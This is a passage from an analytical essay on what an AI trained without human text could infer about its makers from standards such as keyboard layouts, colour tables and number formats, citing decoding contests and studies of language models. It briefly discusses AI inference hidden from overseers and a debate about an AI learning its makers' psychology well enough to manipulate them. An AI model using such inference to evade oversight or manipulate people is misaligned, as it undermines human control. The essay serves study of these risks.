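The reasoner would conclude from QWERTY that the top row was the easiest to reach and that most people were left-handed. Dvorak's layout would lead to better guesses, because he designed it for touch typists, whose fingers rest on the middle row. Even then, identifying the easiest of three rows would provide at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, and identifying the stronger hand would add at most one more.

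QWERTY could not have been designed for modern touch typing, which came later. In 1878 one of the first typing teachers taught his pupils to use three fingers of each hand, and a rival introduced a four-finger method in 1882. A trade journal was still recommending two fingers of each hand in 1887.

### AZERTY, QWERTZ and QZERTY

Comparing national layouts would help separate the influence of language from that of machinery. French keyboards use AZERTY, German ones use QWERTZ, and Italian typewriters used QZERTY. Each differs from QWERTY by only a few letters. Kay argues that the changes kept the typebars for common letter pairs apart in each language. On a Remington, QWERTY put the Z typebar between those for A and S, which suits English but not Italian, where A and Z often occur together, as in *piazza*. The Italian and French layouts put W there instead, and the German one put Y.

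Kay counted the pairs that this one position would create in a novel in each language:

| Language | With QWERTY | With the national layout |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 3,375 | 3 |
| German | 146 | 14 |
| French | 46 | 2 |
| Spanish | 1,330 | no separate layout |

The Italian figures fit this explanation well. The French figures are less persuasive, because 46 possible jams in a whole novel seem too few to justify a new keyboard. Spanish typists kept QWERTY, although they had far more to gain from a change. Kay suggests the Spanish-speaking market was too small to warrant a separate layout.

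The position of M suggests that the French layout, AZERTY, branched off from QWERTY earlier than the German layout, QWERTZ. AZERTY still has M to the right of L, where it was on the machines of the 1870s, while QWERTZ has it next to N, as QWERTY did after 1882. Scholars reconstruct the history of a manuscript in a similar way, from the errors its copies share.

### Recovering the layout from typing errors

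A reasoner could discover the order of a keyboard's keys from typing errors, without a description of the keyboard. People often hit a key next to the one they want, so their errors indicate which letters are neighbours. Scientific papers, program comments and bug reports all contain such errors, and a filter that removed text about people or keyboards would leave most of them.

The reasoner could start with misspellings that differ by one letter from a common word, such as "tge" for "the". Let n(a→b) be the number of times b appears where the writer meant a, and n(a) the number of times writers meant a. The closeness of two letters is then:

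closeness(a, b) = (n(a→b) + n(b→a)) / (n(a) + n(b))

Dividing by the totals prevents common letters from seeming close to every other letter. The reasoner could then use multidimensional scaling, which arranges the letters as points on a plane, with the most closely related pairs nearest each other. Of the 325 possible pairs of letters, 55 are neighbours on QWERTY.

Suppose that people who miss G hit one of its six neighbours 60 per cent of the time and otherwise hit any of the other 19 letters at random. In 100 such errors, each neighbour would appear about ten times and each other letter about twice. If people left one such error in every 200 letters, a text of 520,000 letters would contain 2,600 errors, an average of 100 per letter. Rare letters would need more text. Z makes up only about one in 1,000 letters of English, so collecting 100 errors by people aiming for Z would take 20 million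 letters. Errors by people who hit Z while aiming for A or S would help to locate Z on the keyboard with less text.

The resulting map could be upside down or a mirror image, since closeness does not distinguish left from right. Computer games could show the correct orientation, because many use W, A, S and D to move up, left, down and right. Programmers also fill test files with strings such as "asdf", which reveal parts of rows directly.

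Spelling mistakes would distort the map. Someone who writes "seperate" has confused two vowels that sound alike in that word, but the method would count the error as evidence that A and E are neighbours, which they are not. Errors that swap M and N are harder to interpret because the letters sound similar and are also neighbours. Counting each misspelled word only once would help, since people repeat their spelling mistakes, while slips of the finger are scattered across many words. Errors in very easy words are more likely to be slips. According to Time magazine, Dvorak found that high-school typists often misspelled "on" and "which" because the keys required awkward movements. Spelling checkers remove many errors of both kinds, and scanned documents add others because scanning software confuses letters that look alike.

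Some typing errors are informative because the distance between keys does not explain them. The psychologist Jonathan Grudin found that typists sometimes press the mirror-image key with the same finger of the other hand, such as D instead of K. A reasoner that saw a link between these letters, and between other mirrored pairs, could infer that the typists had two symmetrical hands.

Records of when people press each key would be even better evidence. Galbraith and Kay cite a 2018 study by Dhakal and colleagues that collected 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers. People generally typed two letters faster when they used different hands. With enough data, a reasoner could try to split the alphabet into two groups so that typing two letters from different groups was usually faster than typing two from the same group. The pattern would be blurred because few of the volunteers used all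 ten fingers, and self-taught typists, some of whom were almost as fast as trained ones, used many different combinations of fingers.

### The 2019 revision of AZERTY

In 2019 the French standards organisation AFNOR published an improved AZERTY, with new positions for many accented letters and symbols. Anna Feit and colleagues helped to design it with an optimisation program, which searches for the arrangement with the lowest score on a formula called the objective function. In simplified form, theirs was:

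cost = w₁ × typing time + w₂ × strain + w₃ × distance between related characters + w₄ × distance from old positions

The weights w₁ to w₄ set the importance of each aim. Typing time depends on how often one character follows another and how long people take to move between the two keys:

typing time = Σ p(a, b) t(a, b)

Here p(a, b) is the frequency of the pair in French text, and t(a, b) is the time between pressing the keys for a and b. The times come from measurements of people typing, and the strain term penalises awkward positions of the fingers and wrist.

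A reasoner with this program and its data would have a table of how quickly human hands move, comparable to the tables of human vision behind the colour standards. With only the finished layout, it would have to work out which features reflect human hands and which reflect language, habit or the designers' choice of weights. The positions of the 26 ordinary letters would not help, because the designers left them where French typists already expected them.

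## What people and trained models have recovered from raw data

The reasoner is hypothetical, but people in public contests have tried part of its task, working out what unlabelled files contain. Researchers have also tested whether trained models learn human notation, human-like vision, and facts not stated in their training data.

### A mock message from another star

*Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (Heller, 2018) describes a contest that began in April 2016 with a string of 1,902,341 binary digits posted on Twitter and Facebook. Heller, an astrophysicist, asked readers to imagine that a telescope had received it at about 452 megahertz from a star 50 light years away. The string's length has only three prime factors, 7, 359 and 757, which helped solvers lay it out as seven pages, each 359 pixels wide and 757 high. One page counts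 upwards in binary and another lists prime numbers. Later pages show a wave, an alien, a transmitter and some planets.

Above each picture are two very large numbers, a length and a time, in units that the solver has to work out. The length for the wave is 1.6368 × 10³⁴, and a signal at 452 megahertz has a wavelength of 66.3 centimetres. The length for the alien is 6.048 × 10³⁴, so its height is:

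66.3 cm × 6.048/1.6368 = 245 cm

In the same way, the message's supposed travel time of 50 years gives a lifespan of 180 years. Heller's unit of length was about 2.5 times the Planck length, a natural unit that physicists calculate from three constants. Some solvers noticed the discrepancy, but it didn't affect the result because the unit cancels out of the ratio.

Solvers grounded the message in the wavelength of its signal, a physical length they knew before they read it. A file in a training set has no such signal, so a reasoner would have to find grounding elsewhere.

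The first solutions arrived the next day. The Planetary Habitability Laboratory (2016) at the University of Puerto Rico reports that by the June deadline, 66 individuals or teams had answered all six of Heller's questions correctly, and about 30 others had sent answers that were not fully correct. These figures make the message look easier than it was, because Heller gave hints, including the prime factors and the fact that the digits formed a picture, and someone posted a spoiler online on 7 May. Most entries before that date were wrong, and most later ones were right. Heller estimates that about half the correct solutions benefited from online discussion.

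The questions also helped solvers interpret the numbers above the alien, because one asked for the aliens' typical height and another for their lifespan. Heller acknowledges that nobody has shown that people would interpret the numbers correctly without the questions. One participant found a meaning Heller had not intended, pointing out that 359 is the largest prime below 360, the number of degrees in a circle.

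A message can be much harder to interpret than to extract from raw data. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) describes an art project in which a spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a mock alien message in May 2023. A community of 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the radio data in ten days and found white dots in five clusters on a black background. They then proposed hundreds of interpretations, some in braille or origami. After a year, Ken Chaffin and his daughter Keli recognised the clusters as five amino acids.

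Finding the layout may not require a person. Science News reports on Hector Zenil's method for finding a message's dimensions from its bits. Its example is a message that astronomers sent from Arecibo, which forms a picture at 23 pixels per row and looks random at any other width. A reasoner could use such a method to detect that it had a picture, but not to learn what the picture showed.

### A list of numbers solved in two days

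In 2022 members of an online forum held a contest based on Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*. The organiser posted a file with no description and gave participants two weeks to find a program that would generate it, which they did in two days.

Participants noticed that every eighth byte had one of only four values, which suggested blocks of eight bytes. One of them recognised a standard computer format for fractional numbers. Read that way, the file contained 2,095 numbers, beginning:

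1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05

Some numbers were half of an earlier one, and others came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15. The winning participant worked out the rule from these patterns. The program takes two neighbouring numbers, x and y, and adds three new ones to the end of the list:

xy + 1, x − y, y − x

It then moves forward two places. If x or y is larger than 2 in size, the program instead adds x/2 and moves forward one place. The first pair includes 2.1, so the program adds half of 1.3, which is 0.65. The second pair also includes 2.1 and gives 1.05. The third pair, −0.5 and 0.65, gives the next three numbers: 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

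The file also contained a clue to the number base its maker used. When one participant wrote the early numbers as fractions, all the denominators were products of twos and fives. The program halves, multiplies, adds and subtracts, so it could not have produced a factor of five in a denominator from whole numbers. The fives came from the starting values, 13/10 and 21/10, so whoever chose those values probably counted in tens or a multiple of ten.

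The organiser later regretted using a standard number format, and the winner said recognising it had saved a lot of time. Someone who had never seen the format would first have had to work out that each block of 64 bits contained a sign, a power of two and a fraction.

A harder contest, *Challenge*, followed. Its generating program was about as short as the first contest's but took nearly ten minutes to run, and its author expected nobody to find it. A short, orderly process can therefore produce data that is extremely hard to explain, so failing to decode a file would not show that it contains no clues.

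### A photograph disguised as alien data

The organiser of another contest had argued that a raw camera file would be practically impossible to decode without knowledge of the camera. To test such claims, they prepared a 2,100,086-byte file meant to look like the output of an alien sensor.

One participant found that the data came in groups of seven bits. The last bit of each group was a parity bit, which computers add to detect transmission errors. Without the parity bits, four groups made one 24-bit value, and exactly 600,000 of these values followed the header. The participant also recognised the pattern of a Bayer filter and estimated the missing colours. This produced a picture of a bismuth crystal, which an image search could match to a stock photograph.

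By the next morning the participant had also worked out how the organiser had calculated the values:

stored value = 65,793 × original value + noise

The original values ran from 0 to 255, as in an ordinary digital picture, and were multiplied by 65,793 to fill the 24-bit range. The noise never exceeded 1,676, far less than the gap of 65,793 between neighboring values, so anyone who noticed the gaps could remove it completely.

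The participant also identified faint square blocks in the picture as traces of JPEG, and guessed that the organiser had shrunk a photograph of about 2,000 by 1,200 pixels. Halving its width and height would leave 600,000 pixels and turn JPEG's 8×8 blocks into 4×4 ones. That block size fits the participant's earlier suspicion that the colour filter repeated every four pixels. The organiser had saved the picture in an uncompressed format and had not checked for signs of JPEG. The blocks were still detectable after that conversion, the shrinking, the colour filter and the added noise.

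The participant complained that the file was too obviously human, citing first the artificial noise and stretched 8-bit values, then the traces of JPEG. These reasons came from knowing sensors and file formats, not from reasoning about human eyes.

The same participant tried to compress the file as much as possible. A general-purpose compressor reduced the rearranged data to 713,248 bytes. A special-purpose method that used the participant's knowledge of the file reduced it to 712,439 bytes, only 0.1 per cent less. Most of what remained was noise, which took about 465,000 bytes to store however well anyone understood the picture. The method also contained no useful description of the crystal.

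Language models learn by predicting data, and better prediction allows better compression. Training therefore rewards a model for learning a fact about its makers only if the fact improves its predictions. The reward would be tiny for one noisy picture, but it would grow if the same fact helped predict millions of pictures.

### What the solvers already knew

The solvers had an advantage over the reasoner because they already knew binary numbers, the standard format for fractions, parity bits, Bayer filters and JPEG. Heller's solvers also shared a culture and a scientific education with the sender. About half of them had a bachelor's degree or a doctorate as their highest qualification, mostly in the natural sciences.

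A domain-restricted AI might also know many of these formats if its training data included software. The contests suggest that such an AI could quickly recover the contents of an unlabelled file. They provide little evidence about whether it could then use those contents to learn about the maker's body. Only Heller asked about bodies, and the message was designed to include height and lifespan.

### Base-ten digits inside language models

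Language models learn from enormous amounts of decimal text, and they appear to adopt its number base internally. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, examined two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with probes. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to read some property from a model's internal values. These probes looked for the digits of a number arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock. In base b, the digit t has the position:

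(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. In base ten, the probes recovered every digit for 91 per cent of the numbers in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral, averaged over most of the models' layers. In most other bases, the figure was no more than 20 per cent. Base five did relatively well, as it did in the test for round numbers in package sizes.

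The result is more surprising for Llama than for Mistral because Llama receives each number from 0 to 999 as a single unit, while Mistral receives each digit separately.

Llama's mistakes also suggested that it worked with digits. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. To test this, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle while the model was running, which should change the digit by five, so that 375 becomes 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and came close in about half. A random replacement would have matched it in 0.1 per cent. The digits therefore affect Llama's answers, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that it also stores numbers in other ways.

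Levy and Geva attribute the choice of base ten to the training data. A model could learn base ten from the numerals however many fingers people had. An inspector who found these circles in a model would learn which notation the model was trained on, but would gain no further evidence that people have ten fingers, because the circles reflect the same historical choice as the text. Evidence that a model had inferred something about hands would have to come from its answers to questions that depend on hands.

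### Contrast sensitivity in vision models

JPEG's table of quantization steps reflects human contrast sensitivity. If a model developed the same sensitivity just by learning from photographs, a reasoner could predict much of the table from how the world looks.

In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared 43 trained image encoders, the parts of vision models that turn a picture into internal values. In a typical test, they gave an encoder a plain grey image and the same image with a faint striped patch, then measured the angle between its two responses. They varied the contrast of the stripes from half to twice the level people can just detect.

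An encoder with human sensitivity would respond equally to all patterns that people can barely see, and more strongly to the same patterns at higher contrast. The score is the rank correlation between the encoder's response and the contrast as a multiple of the human threshold. A perfect match scores 1. Cai and colleagues also scored the raw pixel values, with no encoder, and ColorVideoVDP, a program that one of them had helped build to imitate human vision.

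| Test | Raw pixels | Best trained encoder | ColorVideoVDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey stripes of different fineness | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Grey noise of different fineness | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Stripes at different brightness levels | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Stripes hidden by similar stripes | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Stripes hidden by noise | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

The raw pixels are an important control because a score that looks fairly human may have nothing to do with training. In the first test, only 9 of the 43 trained encoders did better than the raw pixels. Some of the top encoder's lead may also be luck, since it is the best of 43.

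The last two tests are more convincing. They measure how well one pattern hides another, the visual counterpart of masking in sound. All eight versions of DINOv2, a model that learned from photographs without human labels, beat the raw pixels in both tests, and DINOv2 had the best score in each.

Cai and colleagues suggest that photographs contain many patterns that partly hide one another but few faint patterns on plain backgrounds. Their method cannot confirm this explanation. If they are right, a reasoner could learn from photographs alone how busy backgrounds hide detail, but it would still need something like JPEG's table to find out how faint a pattern people can see.

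Human standards also affected the tests. The encoders received images in sRGB, whose brightness curve already suits the human eye. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why the encoders, like people, became less sensitive in dim light. They also had to assume how many pixels fill one degree of the visual field, and they call their choice of 60 arbitrary. JPEG's table doesn't specify this number either, so no one can read visual acuity directly from it.

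### Colour and pitch learned from text

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine explorers reaching a planet whose inhabitants have vanished and left only a huge archive of text. They ask how much the explorers could learn from it about the inhabitants' senses. In place of the archive, the researchers used three language models trained on human text: GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

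The researchers asked each model to rate how similar two colours, musical notes or other sensations were, and compared the average of ten ratings with human data. The best correlations were 0.92 for pitch and 0.89 for both loudness and colour. They were lower for spoken consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and the sounds of different musical instruments (0.42). People also disagree with each other. The correlation between two halves of the human data was 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4 did about as well as could be expected on both.

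The models' similarity ratings also reflected the close relationship that Western listeners hear between notes an octave apart. The ratings generally fell as the distance between notes grew, but rose sharply at 12 semitones, or one octave, where one note has twice the frequency of the other.

The models could not have memorised the human ratings for pitch and consonants, because the researchers had only recently collected them, but the other four sets came from published studies. Each prompt also included three human ratings as examples, a small fraction of the total.

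The colour result is harder to interpret. The original study used 14 lights of known wavelength, but the language models received them as codes for amounts of red, green and blue. Comparing the codes alone would show that some colours were alike, so part of the agreement may come from the RGB notation, which was designed for the three types of cone in the human eye.

GPT-4 was probably trained on pictures as well as text, but this does not seem to explain its results, because it improved on the older models by about as much for pitch as for colour. In another test, GPT-4 chose names for 330 colours, and its choices depended on the language of the question. In Russian, which has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, it divided the blues much as Russian speakers do. The colour codes did not change with the language, so it must have learned this division from text.

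GPT-4 still did not fully agree with people. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings, its English colour names scored 0.59 against the human participants' names, while an earlier laboratory study of people scored about 0.74. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found a similar gap in ratings of how strongly people experience things through each sense. Larger models came closer to the human ratings, but every model was further from them than people were from each other.

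For a domain-restricted AI, the source of this knowledge matters more than its accuracy. People often write about octaves and the color blue, and when Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves and hues. It probably did not have to infer the structure of hearing from evidence as indirect as a sampling rate. Developers who removed text about human experience would remove most of the text that made these results possible.

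### Facts that no document states

Removing explicit statements of a fact from the training data might not stop a model from learning it if the model can combine indirect evidence from many documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this by further training GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with code names such as "City 50337". That name stood for Paris, but no training document said so. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not just pick a close neighbour.

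After about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, the model named the correct city 56 per cent of the time. It also gave a 57 per cent probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The researchers compared these results with the model's answers about the other hidden cities to check that it was not just naming famous places. The model answered without writing out any reasoning, so an overseer reading only its output would not have seen how it reached the answer.

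Another test used coins. The model learned to predict individual flips of coins that came up heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. From the probabilities that the trained models later gave to each bias, the researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4. The evidence in each flip is weak. For the 80 per cent coin, the average is:

0.8 log₂(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.037 bits

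A rainfall reading from an observer who strongly prefers multiples of five hundredths provides about 0.32 bits, nearly nine times as much. So models that are now several generations old could gather statistical evidence much weaker than the habits in the rainfall archive. But their training data was designed for this task, and each coin had its own name. In a general training set, a model would also have to learn which readings belonged together and recognize that the observer was worth learning about.

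The models were unreliable on harder tasks. GPT-3.5 often failed to identify a pair of mathematical functions when the data named neither, although it did better than chance. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Treutlein and colleagues doubted that the models of 2024 could make such inferences where safety was at stake. That judgement may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

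More recent work extends the range of facts that models can infer. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they meet later. It also discusses a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that models can describe behaviour they have learned only from examples. In other experiments it discusses, models learned more from sources whose statements had proved reliable. The reasoner has a similar task, because reliability is a property of whoever wrote the text.

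All these models started with a great deal of relevant knowledge. GPT-3.5 could identify City 50337 because it had been trained on text about where Paris is and what people eat there. A model trained without any text about hands would have no list of possible hands to compare with decimal notation.

### An experiment with invented makers

None of these studies tested whether a capable model trained without human text could describe its makers' bodies. An obvious test would be to train a model on mathematics, physics, software and instrument readings, then ask it how many fingers its makers had. But an answer of ten would be hard to interpret, because the training data might have included a stray sentence about hands, or the model might favour ten because it is so common in decimal data.

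Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing the makers. They could design several hundred imaginary species with random numbers of fingers and colour receptor types and random limits of hearing, and write a set of technical files for each. They would then train copies of the model further, each on the files of one species. The links between bodies and standards would have to be loose, so that some twelve-fingered species counted in tens and some species with four receptor types used three colour channels.

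A comment on *Challenge* recommends that people making such files give every layer of the data a recognisable regularity and avoid copying accidents of human history, such as three colour receptors covering wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres.

The model would also need a way to answer. If its training included the anatomy of non-human animals, researchers could ask it about fingers directly. A model trained only on physics would not understand that question, but it could still design something for the makers to use, for example by choosing the frequency of an alarm or the colours of a warning light.

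| Question | Evidence in the files | Changed files for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| How many fingers? | Decimal numerals | The same data in base 12 |
| How many colour receptors? | Three-channel pictures | Four-channel pictures |
| What pitch for an alarm? | Music at 44,100 samples per second | Music at 20,000 samples per second |
| How many teeth? | None | No change |

The question about teeth would detect leaks, because a model that answered it better than chance must have learned about the species from something other than the standards. Another check would include a drawing of a glove in some sets of files. If the model could not count the glove's fingers, it would be too weak for its other failures to show much about what the files contain.

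Because the researchers would choose the links themselves, they could calculate how confident a model should be. With the earlier example's six equally likely finger counts and likelihood ratio of 10, a model given decimal files should assign a 67 per cent probability to its makers having had ten fingers. A model that assigned 99 per cent would probably be treating copies of the same choice as independent evidence. The experiment could not measure the real strength of the link between hands and number bases, because the researchers would have to assume it.

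Researchers could run a cheaper version of the experiment now by giving existing models files from invented species. These models know a lot about people, so the test would measure their skill at this kind of inference but not show whether a domain-restricted AI could do it. In the full experiment, a model trained without human text might be much less capable than one trained normally. Researchers would need to repeat it with models of several sizes, because a small model's failure would be poor evidence about a larger one.

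## What the clues add up to, and what they leave open

Until someone runs an experiment like that, the only way to estimate what a capable reasoner could learn about people from all these standards together is to combine the clues by hand. Adding up the bits would overstate the total because many clues share a source. Interpreting any of them also requires assumptions about how a species designs its standards.

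### How much a few frames can show

In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argues that an ideal reasoner could learn far more from a little data than people expect. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Yudkowsky also gives two limits. One bit of data cannot, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and it gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with in any world the reasoner considers possible. The first limit hardly matters here, because picking one of six equally likely finger counts takes only about 2.6 bits (log₂ 6), and the first image the story's characters receive has 4,194,304. The second limit matters much more, because all those bits could be useless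 for counting fingers.

The computational physicist titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that many simpler hypotheses fit the same frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull equally on everything. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. A video of two apples falling side by side would seem to count against Newton's explanation, because the apples would not visibly approach each other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds, and a light breeze would move them much further.

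More footage would not necessarily help. Once twenty frames show that an apple accelerates steadily, another adds almost nothing. To measure the attraction between two objects, Henry Cavendish had to build equipment with a 160-kilogram ball and shield it from the wind.

The disagreement is partly about what Yudkowsky meant. titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would give the right theory a high probability, whereas the story says only that it would consider the theory. That weaker claim is easier to defend but less useful. A reasoner studying decimal files could easily consider the possibility that humans have ten fingers, but judging how likely that was would be harder.

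At the end, titotal reveals that the two example pictures, of an apple and some grass, were computer graphics made without any law of gravitation between masses. The pictures could mislead someone inferring physics, but they would not mislead someone inferring the makers' colour vision, because artists and photographers both save their images in red, green and blue.

### The video of a falling rock

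Readers of Yudkowsky's story argued in the comments about whether an AI could learn human psychology from a video of a falling rock. Nick thought not, because any number of alien species could have made the same video. Marcello replied with seven things the video might show, and thought they would reveal a lot about human psychology. The last column of this table gives the main difficulty with each.

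| Evidence in the video | What Marcello thought it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The rock's acceleration | Strength of gravity | The scale of the picture is unknown |
| Small departures from steady acceleration | Density of the air | The effect on a rock is tiny |
| The rock's appearance | Chemistry of the planet | Many minerals look alike |
| Lens flares and similar flaws | Structure of the camera | The AI must understand optics |
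| The spectrum of the light | Composition of the light source | RGB keeps only three numbers |
| The RGB format | Colours the makers see | The channels have no wavelengths attached |
| The existence of a video | That the makers use sight, not sonar | People also make ultrasound pictures |

A later commenter raised the problems with air resistance and the spectrum, and doubted that an AI could calculate the properties of minerals from basic physics. Another reader, Caledonian, had already objected that Marcello assumed the AI knew about planets, gravity, minerals, optics and human vision. Marcello answered that, given a long enough video, an AI could in principle try every possible body of background knowledge and keep the one that explained the video best, but admitted that nobody had enough computing power for this.

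Even the strength of gravity would be hard to work out. Suppose the rock falls 200 pixels in half a second. That fits Earth's gravity if each pixel covers about 6 millimetres of the scene, and Mars's if each covers about 2.3 millimetres. To tell which is right, the AI would need to know the size of something in the picture.

Nick accepted that most of the list was plausible, apart from the chemistry, but replied that even "oxygen-breathing trichromats" (trichromats have three types of colour receptor) could have a wide range of psychologies, so the ways to manipulate the makers could also vary widely. Nick saw a non-negligible chance that evolution strongly pushes intelligent species towards similar minds, in which case an AI could guess the makers' psychology.

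Marcello was right that a video of a falling rock contains more evidence about its makers than the rock's motion does. The rock would fall the same way whoever filmed it, but people chose the video's format to suit their own eyes. Nick was also right that someone could know how people see and still know little about what would persuade them.

### When two clues are really one

Two independent clues with likelihood ratios of 10 give a combined ratio of 100. *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability* (2013) states the condition for multiplying them, which is that the clues must be independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Otherwise, the second ratio has to take the first clue into account. With H for the hypothesis and E₁ and E₂ for the clues:

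combined ratio = P(E₁ | H)/P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | E₁, H)/P(E₂ | E₁, not H)

Suppose a feature of some standard has a probability of 0.5 if H is true and 0.05 if it is false, and a second standard has the same feature. There is a probability c that the second standard's designers copied the feature, or took it from the same measurements, in which case it would match whether or not H is true. If they did not, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05 again. The second ratio is then:

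(c + 0.5(1 − c)) / (c + 0.05(1 − c))

The last column of the table assumes that the odds on H were 1 to 20 before either clue.

| Chance of copying, c | Ratio from the second clue | Combined ratio | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 38 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 14 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 10.5 | 34% |

Even a one-in-ten chance of copying cuts the combined ratio by more than half. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013) likewise found that methods for diagnosing disease overcounted the evidence when they wrongly treated observations as independent. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, recommends treating correlated clues as a single joint event.

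Colour standards could easily mislead a reasoner in this way, because three related figures can look like separate signs that human eyes are especially sensitive to green light. High-definition television gives green a weight of 0.7152 in its brightness formula, JPEG gives it 0.587, and the candela's definition uses a frequency that people see as green. Both weights come from the 1931 standard observer, and they differ because engineers calculated them for different sets of red, green and blue lights. A CIE guide links the candela's definition to the agreed curves for how bright each wavelength looks, so the candela is not independent evidence either.

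An error shared by several standards can reveal their common source. A reasoner that also had Stiles and Burch's later measurements could find that several standards repeat the CIE 1931 standard observer's error at short wavelengths, and conclude that those standards were not based on separate tests of the eye.

Varied clues are usually safer than similar ones, but Claveau and Grenier show that this rule has exceptions. For example, a reasoner that suspected that a file was damaged might learn more from a second copy of the same table than from a different standard.

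### What zoology would add

Clues about one trait can also help with another, if the reasoner knows enough about animals. The cone pigments of Old World monkeys are most sensitive at almost the same wavelengths as human ones. A reasoner with measurements of a macaque's cones could test whether weighted sums of the human colour-matching functions reproduce them, allowing for small differences in the lens and the yellow pigment. If they do, the weights would approximate the matrix that the colour tables leave unknown.

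The match would also suggest that the makers were related to monkeys. Most monkeys and apes have five digits on each hand, so a reasoner that was 90 per cent sure of the relationship would be nearly as sure that the makers had ten fingers. A colour standard could therefore be better evidence about the makers' hands than decimal notation, which supports only a 28 per cent probability of ten fingers if the reasoner cannot tell why people count in tens.

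### Using one standard to interpret another

A number that can't be interpreted alone can sometimes be interpreted with the help of another standard. In Arthur Frost's 2024 video adaptation of *That Alien Message*, the stars flicker every 1.005 seconds. A viewer asked for more decimal places, hoping to work out how many fingers the aliens had. More digits would help little unless something else showed which unit of time the aliens used.

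The candela can tie PQ, the brightness curve for video, to physical amounts of light. With both standards and some physics, someone could estimate a lower limit on the size of the opening in the makers' eyes.

PQ's 12-bit steps are just small enough to be invisible, which at 0.1 candelas per square metre means 0.93 per cent. The makers could presumably see a slightly larger difference. If all the light had the candela's frequency, at which one watt gives 683 lumens according to BIPM's *SI Brochure* (2021), its power per square metre and per steradian (the unit of solid angle) would be:

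0.1/683 = 1.46 × 10⁻⁴ watts

A photon of this frequency has an energy of 3.58 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so this power amounts to about 4.1 × 10¹⁴ photons per second.

Photons arrive at random, so a count that averages N typically varies by about √N. To detect a difference of 0.93 per cent, an eye therefore needs at least:

N = (1/0.0093)² ≈ 11,600 photons

Suppose the eye judges a patch one degree square, which covers 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ steradians, over a tenth of a second. An opening with an area of A square metres would collect:

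4.1 × 10¹⁴ × 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × A ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁰ A photons

For 11,600 photons, A has to be about 0.93 square millimetres, or a round opening 1.1 millimetres across. Eyes waste most of the light that enters them, so the true opening must be larger. Human pupils widen to several millimetres in dim light. The estimate is very rough, because the size of the patch and the time are guesses. If the eye combined light from a patch four times the area, the minimum width would halve. Even so, the estimate required combining two standards that don't mention pupils.

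Physical measurements can help make sense of colour standards too. The blog The Universe of Discourse describes an imaginary alien visitor who thinks a computer monitor is broken because it shows a mixture of red and green instead of yellow. The alien concludes that something must be wrong with human eyes. A reasoner could reach the same conclusion if its data included the spectra of a lemon and of a screen showing a picture of one.

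### What evolutionary theory leaves open

Artefacts may reveal facts about a species that evolutionary theory never could. How much they add depends partly on how much the theory can predict, which biologists dispute. Jacques Monod thought living things were compatible with first principles but could not be deduced from them, and Stephen Jay Gould argued that evolution would turn out entirely differently if it ran again. Simon Conway Morris disagreed, because unrelated species often evolve similar features, which suggests that physics and natural selection limit the number of workable designs.

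*Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (Solé, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) reviews this dispute and argues that some features of life are probably universal. For instance, living things anywhere would have to turn low-entropy resources into high-entropy waste, and would probably store hereditary information in long, chain-like molecules. Even if this is right, many kinds of toolmaker would still be possible, and artefacts could narrow the range.

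But narrowing the range requires assumptions about how species design things. *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (Dennett, 1990) argues that people work out what an object is for by assuming that its maker designed it well. Its main example is the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. Calculations from the gears show that the mechanism would have modeled the planets' motions accurately by the astronomy of the time, so that was almost certainly its purpose.

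The same assumption works fairly well for the CD sampling rate but badly for QWERTY, where it would imply that most people are left-handed. Dennett acknowledges that people also repurpose old objects, such as an obsolete mainframe computer used as a boat anchor. Engineers did something similar when they stored digital sound on video recorders.

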